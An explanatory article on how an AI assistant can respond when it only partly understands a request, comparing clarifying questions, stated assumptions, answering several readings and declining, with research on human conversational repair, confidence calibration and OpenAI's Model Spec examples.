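# How an AI assistant should act when it only half understands a request

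## What it means to half understand a request

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user. Most run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. An assistant half understands a request when it grasps some of what the user meant, but not enough to know how to respond. It can then ask the user, pick an interpretation and continue, say what it didn't understand, or decline. The right choice depends largely on why it didn't fully understand.

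### Three kinds of partial understanding

A request is ambiguous when it allows two or more readings that call for different responses. For example, a father whose four-year-old has a fever might type, "She had the paracetamol and the antibiotic at noon, when can she have it again?" "It" could mean either medicine, and the two may have different dosing schedules.

Suppose a father types, "How much paracetamol syrup can I give my daughter?" The dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the syrup, and he has mentioned neither. This is underspecification, where a request is understandable but leaves out a detail the assistant needs to carry it out well.

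Comprehension fails when a request is clear to its author but the assistant does not recover its meaning. For example, a user might ask about a medicine in Wolof, a West African language with little usable text on the web for a model to learn from. His message is complete, giving the patient's weight, the medicine's strength and the time of the last dose, but the assistant picks out the medicine's name and misses the phrase about the last dose. Or he might record a voice message in the kitchen while a running tap covers the number before "millilitres".

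The difference matters because it determines who can fix the problem. The father knows which medicine he meant, and he can weigh his daughter and read the label on the bottle, so one short question gets the assistant what it needs. His Wolof message already contains all the necessary information. He can repeat it, simplify it, or switch to French if he speaks it, but he cannot give the model the knowledge of Wolof it lacks. Asking him a question may not help much either, since he will answer in Wolof. The noisy recording is easier to fix because he can turn off the tap and say the number again.

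An assistant can also misunderstand a request without any sign of it. If it hears "fifty" when the father said "fifteen", the request will seem perfectly clear, but the number will be wrong.

Researchers do not use these words uniformly. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a study of software agents that carry out long office and programming tasks, draw the line roughly as above. An ambiguous request has several readings, each with its own potentially complete answer, while an underspecified one cannot be completed without first getting the missing information. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses "underspecified" as the umbrella term. Its working taxonomy covers questions that lack an expected component, contain a word or name that could refer to several things, or have a clear general meaning but an exact meaning that varies with the perspective or level of detail.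 "Richest" in the title seems to be of this last kind, since a club can be rich in revenue or in assets.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), by contrast, call everything ambiguity in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. One of their five categories, "epistemic" ambiguity, includes both requests to recommend a good movie, where only the user knows what counts as good, and requests about things the model has never heard of. This grouping is awkward for deciding whether to ask, because the user can settle the first kind but often not the second. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?* that a question may be ambiguous in the world but not for a given model, which may know of only one of the possible answers.

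The line between ambiguity and underspecification is also not sharp. One could say that the father's question about the dose has many readings, one for each weight his daughter might have, and the table of doses by weight on a medicine carton covers them. The distinction is still useful, because an assistant can cover two readings in a sentence each, but when it lacks three or four details, it would have to cover every combination of their possible values.

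*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification exactly. It treats a task as a set of variables, some with known values, together with rules that connect them and a target variable, which is the answer. The task is underspecified if the known values and the rules leave at least two answers possible. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of further variables that will settle the answer whatever their values turn out to be. In the paper's example, the assistant has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, so *k* is 3, although asking about gills first is enough if the animal is the shark. By the same definition, *k* is 2 for the father's question, where the variables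 needed are weight and strength.

The message also leaves out his daughter's name, but no dose depends on it, so under the definition its absence does not make the request underspecified. An assistant that asked for her name would be over-asking, which means asking when the request was clear enough or when the answer would not change the response.

Outside puzzles and equations nobody can write down all the rules, and Pu and colleagues therefore test by trial whether a missing detail matters. They strip a piece of information out of a task that agents can normally do, and run agents on what is left. If every run fails, the detail was "outcome-critical"; if some runs succeed and the results vary, the task is "divergent"; if the agents reliably fill the gap for themselves, it is "benign". The missing pieces fall into four groups:

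- the goal ("Write the summary", without saying for whom or how long)
- a constraint ("List top customers", by revenue or by number of orders)
- an input ("Use the latest dataset", stored somewhere)
- the context ("Send the report to the team", whichever team that is)

Pu and colleagues had to discard some of the tasks they had removed details from, because what remained still read as a complete request. Without the age range, for example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", a sensible request for something else. Even a careful assistant could not tell from those words that the user had left anything out.

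The user will often not notice either. *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models can ask for the one missing fact in a reasoning problem, gives one reason, which is that people may not know what the model lacks or what the task requires. *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) points to a second. Participants said ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey one particular meaning, and then estimated whether the listener had understood it. They consistently expected to be understood more often than they were. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning in advance did not systematically make this error, which suggests that it comes from being the speaker and not merely from knowing the intended meaning. The experiment concerned speech between people, but a distracted user typing a request is unlikely to do better.

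### The possible responses

An assistant that does notice the gap has roughly six things it can do. The table shows them for the father's messages.

| Response | What the father gets |
|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the paracetamol or the antibiotic?" |
| Silent guess | A time for the next dose, with no sign that the assistant chose between two medicines |
| Stated assumption | "I'm taking 'it' to mean the paracetamol", and then a time |
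| Answering several readings | One time for the paracetamol and another for the antibiotic |
| Stating limits | "I couldn't make out how many millilitres she had", with whatever advice does not depend on the number |
| Declining | No advice on the dose, and perhaps a suggestion to call a pharmacist |

Declining here means abstaining, or withholding an answer because the assistant judges it too likely to be wrong. It does not include refusing a request that breaks a rule. The assistant can also combine responses, for example by saying that it missed a number and asking for it.

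Unlike the other responses, a silent guess looks the same whether the assistant weighed two readings or saw only one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, contrast it with the clarifying question and treat the silent guess as what a helpful assistant should avoid. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines agents that do long searches and write reports, sorts their replies into three classes: the agent asked, it stated an assumption and went ahead, or it showed no sign of recognising a problem. The paper labels the last class "Unaware", but a reader can't tell that from the reply, since the class would also include an agent that noticed the problem and didn't mention it.

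Other studies sort replies into finer classes, but they define those classes differently, so their counts are not directly comparable. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a reply counts as a clarification only if it is under 100 words long and contains a single direct question. A reply with several questions is an "interrogation", and one that gives different answers under different "ifs" is a "hedge". *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* would put the single question and the list of questions in one class. *It Depends* (2025), which studies requests with unclear references, defines a clarification as a request for more information that offers no interpretations. Read strictly, that excludes "Do you mean the paracetamol or the antibiotic?", which most people would call a good clarifying question. A figure for how often models "ask" therefore means little without the definition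 behind it. None of the three schemes has a separate class for replies that say which part of the message the assistant could not make out, though that may be the most useful reply to a damaged recording.

The choice depends partly on how many meanings the request could have. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which a model answers from a collection of documents, describes the ideal reply for each case. If there are two or three possible meanings, the model briefly answers or describes each one. If there are about four to eight, it lists them by name without explanation, and if there are more, it asks directly what kind of thing the user has in mind. All three kinds of reply end by asking for more information. Under this scheme, the model would give a short answer for each of the father's two medicines.

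### How people do it

People misunderstand each other all the time and have well-worn ways of dealing with it. The psychologist Herbert Clark divides understanding into four levels, which Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, illustrate with a recorded exchange. Alan asks Beth whether she was there when they erected the new signs. For the question to succeed, Beth must

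1. attend to his voice (if she had not, she might say "What?"),
2. identify the words (if she missed "erected", she might ask "Did what to the new signs?"),
3. understand what he means by them (in fact she asks "Which new signs?"),
4. consider answering (she could still reply "I don't recall").

Success at a higher level implies success at those below it. When Beth finally answers "no", she shows that she has heard the question, recognised the words and understood which signs he meant. The levels fit the father's messages reasonably well. The running tap causes a failure at the second level, Wolof at the second and third, and the ambiguous "it" at the third. The question without a weight succeeds at the first three levels but fails at the fourth, because the assistant knows exactly what the father wants and cannot give it to him.

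A listener can also understand only part of a sentence. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, list several states a listener can be in, from not noticing that anyone spoke to understanding what the speaker meant. Each state can apply to "all or part of" an utterance. In one of their recordings, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?" She repeats only the part that gave her trouble, and he only needs to answer "yeah".

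Clark and Brennan call this joint work grounding. The two parties try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, so how much understanding is enough depends on the stakes. A listener can follow gossip with only a rough idea of which restaurant a friend means, but someone giving a dose of medicine needs to know exactly which medicine is meant.

They also observe that a fitting answer shows that the listener understood the question, while an answer that does not fit lets the speaker catch the mistake. This partly supports guessing, because the speaker can often spot a wrong guess, but only if the reply reveals which reading the assistant took. "She can have it again at six" does not reveal this, and the father, who has one medicine in mind, will naturally suppose that the assistant had the same one in mind.

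Linguists call it repair when people stop to sort out a problem in a conversation. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) draws on a large collection of taped conversations to list the ways a listener starts a repair. The listener can say "Huh?" or "What?", or be more exact by asking "Who?" or "Where?" or by adding a question word to a piece of the original sentence, as in "All the what?" The listener can also repeat only the troublesome piece ("One ten?"), or offer an interpretation with "You mean" and wait for a yes or no.

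These forms range from weak to strong by how well they locate the trouble. Schegloff and colleagues report two signs that people prefer stronger forms: speakers break off a weak form halfway to replace it with a stronger one, and if the first attempt fails, the next tends to be stronger. In one exchange about where a cousin teaches, the listener goes from "Where" to "Columbia?" to "You mean Manhattan?" In a footnote, they distinguish question words that ask for something the speaker never mentioned. For example, a listener who is told that some people are having a garage sale says "Where". This repairs underspecification, and they rank it as stronger than a "Where?" that asks the speaker to repeat a place name.

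All of that came from English. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) tested it on informal conversation in 12 languages from 8 families, including Mandarin, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. The 48.5 hours of recordings contained 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair, about one every 1.4 minutes. Three types made up 92% of the cases on average: the open request ("Huh?"), the restricted request ("Who?") and the restricted offer ("She had a boy?").

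The types divide the work between speaker and listener differently. "Huh?" takes the listener almost no effort, but the speaker normally has to repeat the whole thing. "She had a boy?" takes the listener more effort, but the speaker can just answer "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that people choose the most specific form they can, so that the listener takes on as much of the effort as possible and the pair do less work overall. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long, in characters, as the utterance they repaired.

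People are as specific as they can be when they ask for clarification, so they say "Huh?" mostly when they caught too little to ask anything more specific. By the study's estimate, the chance that a listener chooses an open form like "Huh?" over a restricted one is 39% in ordinary conditions. It rises to 78% if noise covered the original utterance and to 76% if the listener was busy with something else. If the first open request does not solve the problem, the chance that the next one is also open drops to about 17%.

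An assistant could copy much of this. "How many millilitres did you say?" is better than "Please repeat your message" because it shows the father what the assistant understood, and he only has to give one number. But the measured frequency of repair is a poor guide to how often an assistant should ask, because it comes from relaxed talk among family and friends, where a repair takes moments and many of the problems were in hearing what was said.

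People in the same room can also see and respond to each other, which a typed message does not allow. Clark and Krych had pairs of students build Lego models, with one giving instructions and the other building. The pairs were much slower when the instructor could not see the builder's work. Builders who followed recorded instructions, and so could not respond to the instructor, made many more errors. Someone who types a long request and presses send is in a similar position to the people who made those recordings.

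### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A listener who asks "Who?" rather than "Huh?" has to know which part she understood. Researchers look for something similar in a language model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 attached to each answer, and ask whether that number can be trusted. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of language models in African languages, distinguishes the properties that matter to this question.

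A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Ranking by chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

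Coverage is the share of requests an assistant answers when it abstains on those it is least sure of. It is paired with the error rate on the requests the assistant answers, which ideally falls as coverage shrinks.

A model can be calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Grimbly's example is a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item. It has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. The table compares this model with two invented ones that answer the same 100 questions and also get 30 right.

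| Model | Stated confidence | Average calibration gap | AUROC | Wrong answers if it answers only 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30% on all 100 | 0 points | 0.50 | About 14 |
| Sorting | 90% on 20 questions (18 right), 15% on the other 80 (12 right) | 0 points | 0.79 | 2 |
| Boastful | 99% on the same 20 questions, 95% on the other 80 | 66 points | 0.79 | 2 |

The 0.79 comes from pairing each of the 30 right answers with each of the 70 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,224 of them, and the 852 ties count as half each, which adds 426. The total is 1,650 out of 2,100.

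The boastful model looks the worst of the three but is easy to repair. Someone who has seen its record can read its 99% as 90% and its 95% as 15%, which turns it into the sorting model. The flat model can't be repaired this way. Grimbly notes that recalibration doesn't change the AUROC if it keeps the order of the confidences, and the flat model's confidences have no order. An assistant of this kind could only query all of the father's messages or answer all of them.

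## The case for asking the user

A clarifying question gets the assistant information that only the user has. If a father asks what dose of medicine to give his daughter but doesn't mention her weight, no model can work out her weight from his message. A more capable model can guess better because it has learned more about dosing and what parents usually mean, but it still lacks this child's weight.

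*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) argues that people "leave out what seems obvious" when they ask for something, and that what remains may have several reasonable interpretations. The task is then ill-posed even for an assistant that could carry out all of them, because it still has to find out which one the user means. In an example the paper takes from Rosalind Picard (1995), Arthur uses "city scene" to mean skyscrapers, cars and smog, while Beth thinks of landscaped green areas and colourful people, and neither would think to spell this out.

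They also measured how much missing information a model can supply by itself. They took detailed descriptions of 78 photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details of each, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, then tried to reconstruct the full description. Without asking anything, it recovered 15% of the hidden details. A version trained to ask better questions recovered 78% when it could ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail, but only 14% when it could ask none, so the training hadn't made it better at guessing. The 15% probably understates how well an assistant would guess in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the hidden details at random, with more weight on important ones, whereas people tend to omit what they expect a listener to fill in.

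People may also say less as assistants improve. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. The system will often infer correctly, but if users leave out more as models get better at inference, better models will not necessarily have fewer gaps to fill.

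Asking also lets the user decide. If a request leaves something open and the assistant guesses silently, it makes a choice without the user knowing there was one. M R and colleagues argue that questions "return otherwise automated decisions to users", and that a model's defaults can be a poor substitute for the user's wishes. They cite an experiment in which models chose between products matched on rating and price. Small changes in presentation swayed many of the models, but much less when they had an explicit profile of the user. This argument mainly counts against guessing silently, since an assistant that states its assumption also reveals the choice, though only after making it.

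Both arguments are weaker for failed comprehension, as with the father's Wolof message, because the user has left nothing out.

### How often models have asked

Early chat models almost never asked clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections, of emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. They gave GPT-3.5 each conversation up to the point where the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke, and had it write that turn. In one lesson, a student explains that she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 replies that this is great to hear and a big responsibility.

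The researchers counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgements as grounding acts. GPT-3.5's turns were 77.5% less likely than human turns to contain one. Teachers asked clarifying questions in 3.8% of their turns, compared with 0.6% for the model. In emotional support conversations, human supporters asked them in 3.1% of turns and the model asked none.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers commonly tune models on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In the set of pairs that Shaikh and colleagues examined, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The longer they trained an open model on these pairs, the less the timing of its clarifying questions matched people's. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask did not solve the problem. It then asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns, compared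 with 28% for the human supporters, and the timing of its few clarifying questions matched theirs no better than chance.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used a model to label the turns in real conversations from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%, hence the paper's headline finding that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify. But this compares assistants with users, who have a different role. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns.

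What happened afterwards is stronger evidence. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% with the human assistant. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistant. The collections cover different tasks, so the gap may not be entirely due to the models. In WildChat, users corrected or rephrased an earlier request in 12% of opening turns, but in 30% of turns that came right after another correction or rephrasing. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, although some requests are probably hard throughout.

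Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. One request was just "I need to remove a heart". They trained a model to predict from the request alone how the user would continue, and used its predictions to decide whether the right reply was a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a plain answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. The models were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of those that did. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 54% when given a similar predictor's guidance on when to ask and which kind of question to use, so it could evidently ask questions but did not recognise when they were needed.

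Assistants have since begun to ask more questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites products from OpenAI and Anthropic whose documentation describes asking the user questions. So the quality of the questions now matters at least as much as their number.

### What makes a question good

Almost any request leaves many details open. M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Asking about the food seems more natural, but the table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

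The value of a question can be defined as the expected quality of the best response after the user answers, minus the expected quality of the best response available now. Suppose a father asks when his daughter can have "it" again, and the assistant thinks it 70% likely that he means the paracetamol. If a correct reply counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, guessing is worth 0.7 on average. Once he says which medicine he means, the assistant can give a correct reply, worth 1, so the question is worth 0.3. Asking for his daughter's name is worth nothing, as is asking a question he can't answer, because neither would improve the reply. This measure ignores the trouble of answering.

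So a good question must be one that the user can answer and whose answer changes the response. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) arrived at the same two properties by studying software bug reports. Typical users can answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the optimal version?" They can share an error trace but are unlikely to know the order in which a program's internal components run. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer, but it doesn't tell the user which details would help.

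In a test on 250 fault reports with information removed, a coding agent fixed 22.4% of the faults without asking anything and 41.6% when it had the full report. When GPT-5 first asked an average of 5.1 questions, the agent fixed 35.6%. With a much smaller model trained for both properties, it fixed 36.8% after an average of only 3.0 questions, partly because that model asked more often about the error itself. When answerability was left out of the training, the agent fixed 24.4%, hardly better than without asking. The users were simulated and knew only what was in the original report, so real users might be able to answer some of the questions that counted as unanswerable.

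*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives similar instructions to a model that picks the best of several candidate questions. The model should prefer specific, answerable questions that narrow down the user's intent the most, and penalise those that only rephrase the request. The table applies these criteria to the father's other message, "How much paracetamol syrup can I give my daughter?"

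| Question | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Can you tell me more?" | Bad: he can answer, but doesn't know what to add |
| "What is her name?" | Bad: no answer would change the dose |
| "How quickly does her liver clear paracetamol?" | Bad: it could matter, but he can't know |
| "How much does she weigh, and does the label say 120 mg or 250 mg per 5 ml?" | Good: he can check both, and the dose depends on them |

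The last question also lists possible strengths, so he only has to pick one. People likewise prefer asking "She had a boy?" to asking "Huh?"

Offering possible readings is less useful when there are too many to list. The assistant that M R and colleagues trained asked fewer yes-or-no questions than the untrained one and more open questions, such as "What should be included in the background?" In their study, 76 people tried to recreate a photograph. They answered fewer questions with the trained assistant (2.8 per picture against 4.9) and got closer to the original, though their answers were longer. It seems reasonable to offer readings when a request is ambiguous between two or three of them, and to ask an open but pointed question when it leaves out a whole area.

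### People seldom ask about ambiguous words

If people manage without asking about every ambiguity, perhaps assistants should too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 dialogues from a building task in the video game Minecraft, in which an "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" which blocks to place. Experts had marked the places where a word such as "that" could refer to more than one thing. The builders hardly ever asked about these. The researchers found only one case where a later clarifying question was even close to being about such a word.

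But most of these ambiguities were harmless. When the architect says "that's perfect", the builder will do the same thing next whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. The builders did ask when a missing detail affected what they should build, for example "what color blocks?" or "how should they be oriented".

A wrong guess was also easy for them to fix. A builder could place a few blocks and ask "like that?", and the architect could see the result and correct it. The father can't tell whether a time for the next dose is right by looking at it.

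Even in the game, guesses sometimes went wrong. One architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder guessed the wrong block and had to redo the work. Given the same conversation, a language model asked which of two possible places the architect meant. In another dialogue, "the same thing on the other side" led to extensive revision. These are isolated examples. Madge and colleagues had also required the models to ask when an instruction was potentially unclear, and did not measure whether the questions would have helped. The study is a good reason not to query every vague pronoun, but it gives little reason to guess when different readings of a request lead to different actions.

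### A question hands work back to the user

A good question asks the user only for what the assistant can't do itself. Answering it takes some effort, which people use an assistant to save, but a wrong guess also makes work for them. The assistant can't see the bottle, so the father has to read the strength off the label. If the assistant guesses the strength wrong instead, he has to notice the mistake and correct it, which is easier to get wrong than reading the label.

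Zheng and colleagues gave 180 participants everyday decisions to make, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions, each offering two options with a benefit and a downside. Those who answered questions felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9). They asked for changes to suit their preferences after 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% in the other group. Only 17% agreed that answering had been extra effort.

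The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of asking. The researchers selected the best questions from a larger set, and when the assistant did not ask, they chose between the two options at random. A real assistant would try to guess what the user preferred. Participants who had answered questions also spent less time checking the recommendations, and they accepted without changes 52% of those that contained a planted mistake, compared with 39% in the other group.

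## The case for guessing and stating the guess

An assistant can act on the most likely reading of a request and tell the user which one it chose, instead of asking first. Users then have to reply only if it guessed wrong.

Guessing and stating the guess saves the most effort when one reading is much more likely than the others. Suppose that of 100 people who ask about colleges in Rochester, 90 mean the city in New York and 10 mean the one in Minnesota. If the assistant asks which, all 100 have to answer before they get anything. If it lists the New York colleges and names the state, 90 people get what they wanted immediately. The other 10 reply "Minnesota", as they would have if the assistant had asked. The case for guessing depends on most requests having a dominant reading, which seems plausible for everyday ones. For example, someone who asks about the weather usually means today's weather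 where they are.

Stating the guess also lets the user check it. The father who asks when his daughter can have "it" again can't tell whether six o'clock is the right time for the next dose, but he knows which medicine he meant. If the reply begins "I'm taking 'it' to mean the paracetamol", he can catch a wrong guess. Repeating the important details can help even when the assistant hasn't noticed a problem. If it mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and begins its reply "Since she has had 50 millilitres", the father can see that the number is wrong.

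Users often don't know what they have left out, and a draft can show them. Suppose a father wants a note telling his daughter's nursery that she has been ill. If the assistant asks what the note should include, he has to imagine the note. If it drafts one saying she will return on Thursday, he may realise that she will still be taking antibiotics then and the staff will have to give her the midday dose.

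A guess also keeps the work moving. If an assistant asks a question two minutes into a long task, just after the user has gone to lunch, it may get nothing done until he comes back. If it guesses correctly, he returns to finished work.

### How OpenAI came to prefer an attempt

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models, including those behind ChatGPT, to behave. The announcement of the first version, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), explained that researchers and the people who train OpenAI's models would use the document as guidelines. That version, *Model Spec* (2024), told the assistant to ask "rather than guessing" when a request was "markedly unclear" and the user was there to answer. If a program was going to use the output, the assistant was to go ahead despite some ambiguity.

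The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) changed the heading to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The assistant should now typically "take a stab" at the request and tell the user what further information would help. The exceptions are requests where the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, where what the user wants is completely unclear, or where the assistant can't reasonably complete the task with what it has.

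OpenAI argued that trivial questions waste the user's time and attention, and that an assumption the user can correct may work better. Its examples of serious mistakes were a mistaken financial transaction and a text sent to an ex instead of the user's spouse.

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has new text under a heading that begins "Consider uncertainty". Much of it concerns agents, which are assistants that take actions such as sending email or changing files. The spec says the assistant should look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. Where possible, it should begin preliminary work while it asks. It doesn't need approval for steps that the request logically requires, though it should tell the user about them. It should ask before doing anything that the request doesn't clearly imply.

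In the same version, OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. An assistant needs some such assumption to decide which reading is dominant.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists changes on false premises, teenagers and guidance for older models, and a new section about capabilities and limits. It doesn't mention a change to the advice on assumptions.

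Guessing and stating the guess is only a default, and a user who would rather answer questions first can say so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when people haven't stated a preference.

### When to guess and when to ask

OpenAI chooses its examples to show where one kind of reply should replace another, often using hard requests near that boundary. The table shows six from the October 2025 version.

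| Request | Preferred reply | Reply marked as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any memories to include | Write a generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List those in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | Ask whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which of three teams, or give the San Francisco roster if the assistant remembers that the user is a fan | Give the San Francisco roster without any such context |
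| A developer's instruction to translate Python code into JavaScript and output only code | Translate it, with a comment that the code is for Node.js | Ask where the code will run |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Explain that the label is hard to read and ask for the medicine's name | Guess ibuprofen, or just decline |
| Help with a printed page that has glare on it | Mention the glare and ask the user to move the page or read it aloud | Say only that the assistant can't see it |

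The Rochester and Giants requests both contain a name that could refer to several things, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the first calls for a guess and the second for a question. A likely reason is that Rochester, New York, is the larger city and the more obvious place to look for colleges, while San Francisco and New York both have famous teams called the Giants. A roster is also fairly long, so giving the wrong one wastes more of the user's time.

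The bad Giants reply names the San Francisco team, so the user could see the mistake. Evidently the assistant must have some reason to think its guess is right, as well as stating it. In the 2024 version, OpenAI approved of a reply that guessed from the user's location and ended by naming the New York team and Japan's Yomiuri Giants in case the user meant one of those. The later example relies on the assistant's memory of the user and omits that ending. A remembered preference is probably better evidence than a location, but a San Francisco fan can still ask about New York, and the extra sentence takes little time to read.

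The Valentine's card example is harder to reconcile with the advice to attempt first. It's clear what the user wants, and a generic card does no harm. But the assistant has none of the details that would make the card personal, and OpenAI comments that a generic one "would not really advance the conversation". A short draft followed by a question might still advance it more than questions alone, because the user could see whether the tone was wrong.

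The same version has an example of this. A user wants a tweet announcing 40% off baked goods for Mother's Day, and in the preferred reply the assistant writes three versions in different tones, then asks whether to include anything about the brand. The user has already given the discount and the occasion, so a draft can be useful. The card has no such details yet, which may be why OpenAI treats it differently.

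In the code example, another program will probably use the output directly, and a question in place of code could break that program, so the assistant states its assumption in a comment, which the program will ignore but a person can read. The comment mentions Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. If a developer gives the assistant a separate way to ask questions, it should use that when a request is ambiguous. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants more efficient code, and the assistant asks whether it should run faster or use less memory.

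The pill bottle and the page with glare are cases of failed comprehension. The user's words don't suggest what the label says, and the fact that ibuprofen is common is weak evidence that this bottle contains it. If the assistant stated a wrong guess, the user would also have to catch the mistake, and someone who asks what a pill is for is unlikely to notice unless he rereads the label. In both preferred replies, the assistant explains what it couldn't read and gives the user a way to fix the problem.

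An unclear input matters only if the answer depends on the unclear part. Suppose a user's video is blurry. If he asks for nearby Italian restaurants, OpenAI tells the assistant to recommend some without mentioning the blur. If he asks the breed of the dog in the video, which is a pug, the assistant should explain that it can't make out the dog, and it violates OpenAI's guidance if it answers "It looks like a bulldog."

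OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short prompts on 225 points in the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%, and GPT-5 Thinking, which graded its own replies too, on 89%. These scores cover the whole Spec, so a model could do well overall and still ask about Rochester. The test also uses only text, which excludes the pill bottle and the glare.

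### Answering several readings at once

If two readings are about equally likely, the assistant can answer both instead of guessing. This works well for the father's question about "it". The assistant can give one time for the paracetamol and another for the antibiotic in two lines, and he doesn't have to reply because he knows which medicine he meant. In the label on its Giants example, OpenAI allows a "comprehensive answer" as an alternative to asking.

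The method stops working when the answers are long or numerous. Three complete rosters would make the one the user wanted hard to find. Three missing details with three possible values each would require 27 versions. The user also has to pick the right one, and a tired parent can read the wrong line of a long table.

Covering both interpretations of a request usually fails for actions too. An assistant can show a user two possible flights, but it shouldn't book both just because it isn't sure which one he meant. It also shouldn't send a private message to both of his colleagues called Anna.

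Sometimes the assistant can find one response that suits every likely reading. OpenAI advises that if the user's preferences remain unclear, the assistant's assumptions should be acceptable "across plausible scenarios". In one example, a user wants the assistant to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show him the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, so that he can get back any he needs.

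An assistant can also choose wording that avoids a guess. When a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse" before a procedure, OpenAI wants the assistant to write "your nurse" and not "her". The assistant has no reason to guess the nurse's sex, because the advice is the same either way.

### Coding agents that carry on

Coding agents write and change software, often for long stretches without supervision. Some of the sample instructions that OpenAI publishes for developers to give these agents rule out questions about assumptions. One, in the *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet*, tells the agent to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it after finishing. It also tells the agent not to ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions, because the agent "can always adjust later". That reason makes sense for much programming work, since developers normally keep earlier versions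 of their code and can undo a change.

OpenAI's longer guide to GPT-5, which the Chinese site 53AI reproduces, contains the same instruction and adds that the agent should never hand a task back because of uncertainty. But it also advises developers to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. A shopping agent should ask before paying if it has even a small doubt, but even a large doubt should seldom stop it from searching. Likewise, it should take much less doubt for a coding agent to ask before deleting a file than before searching through files.

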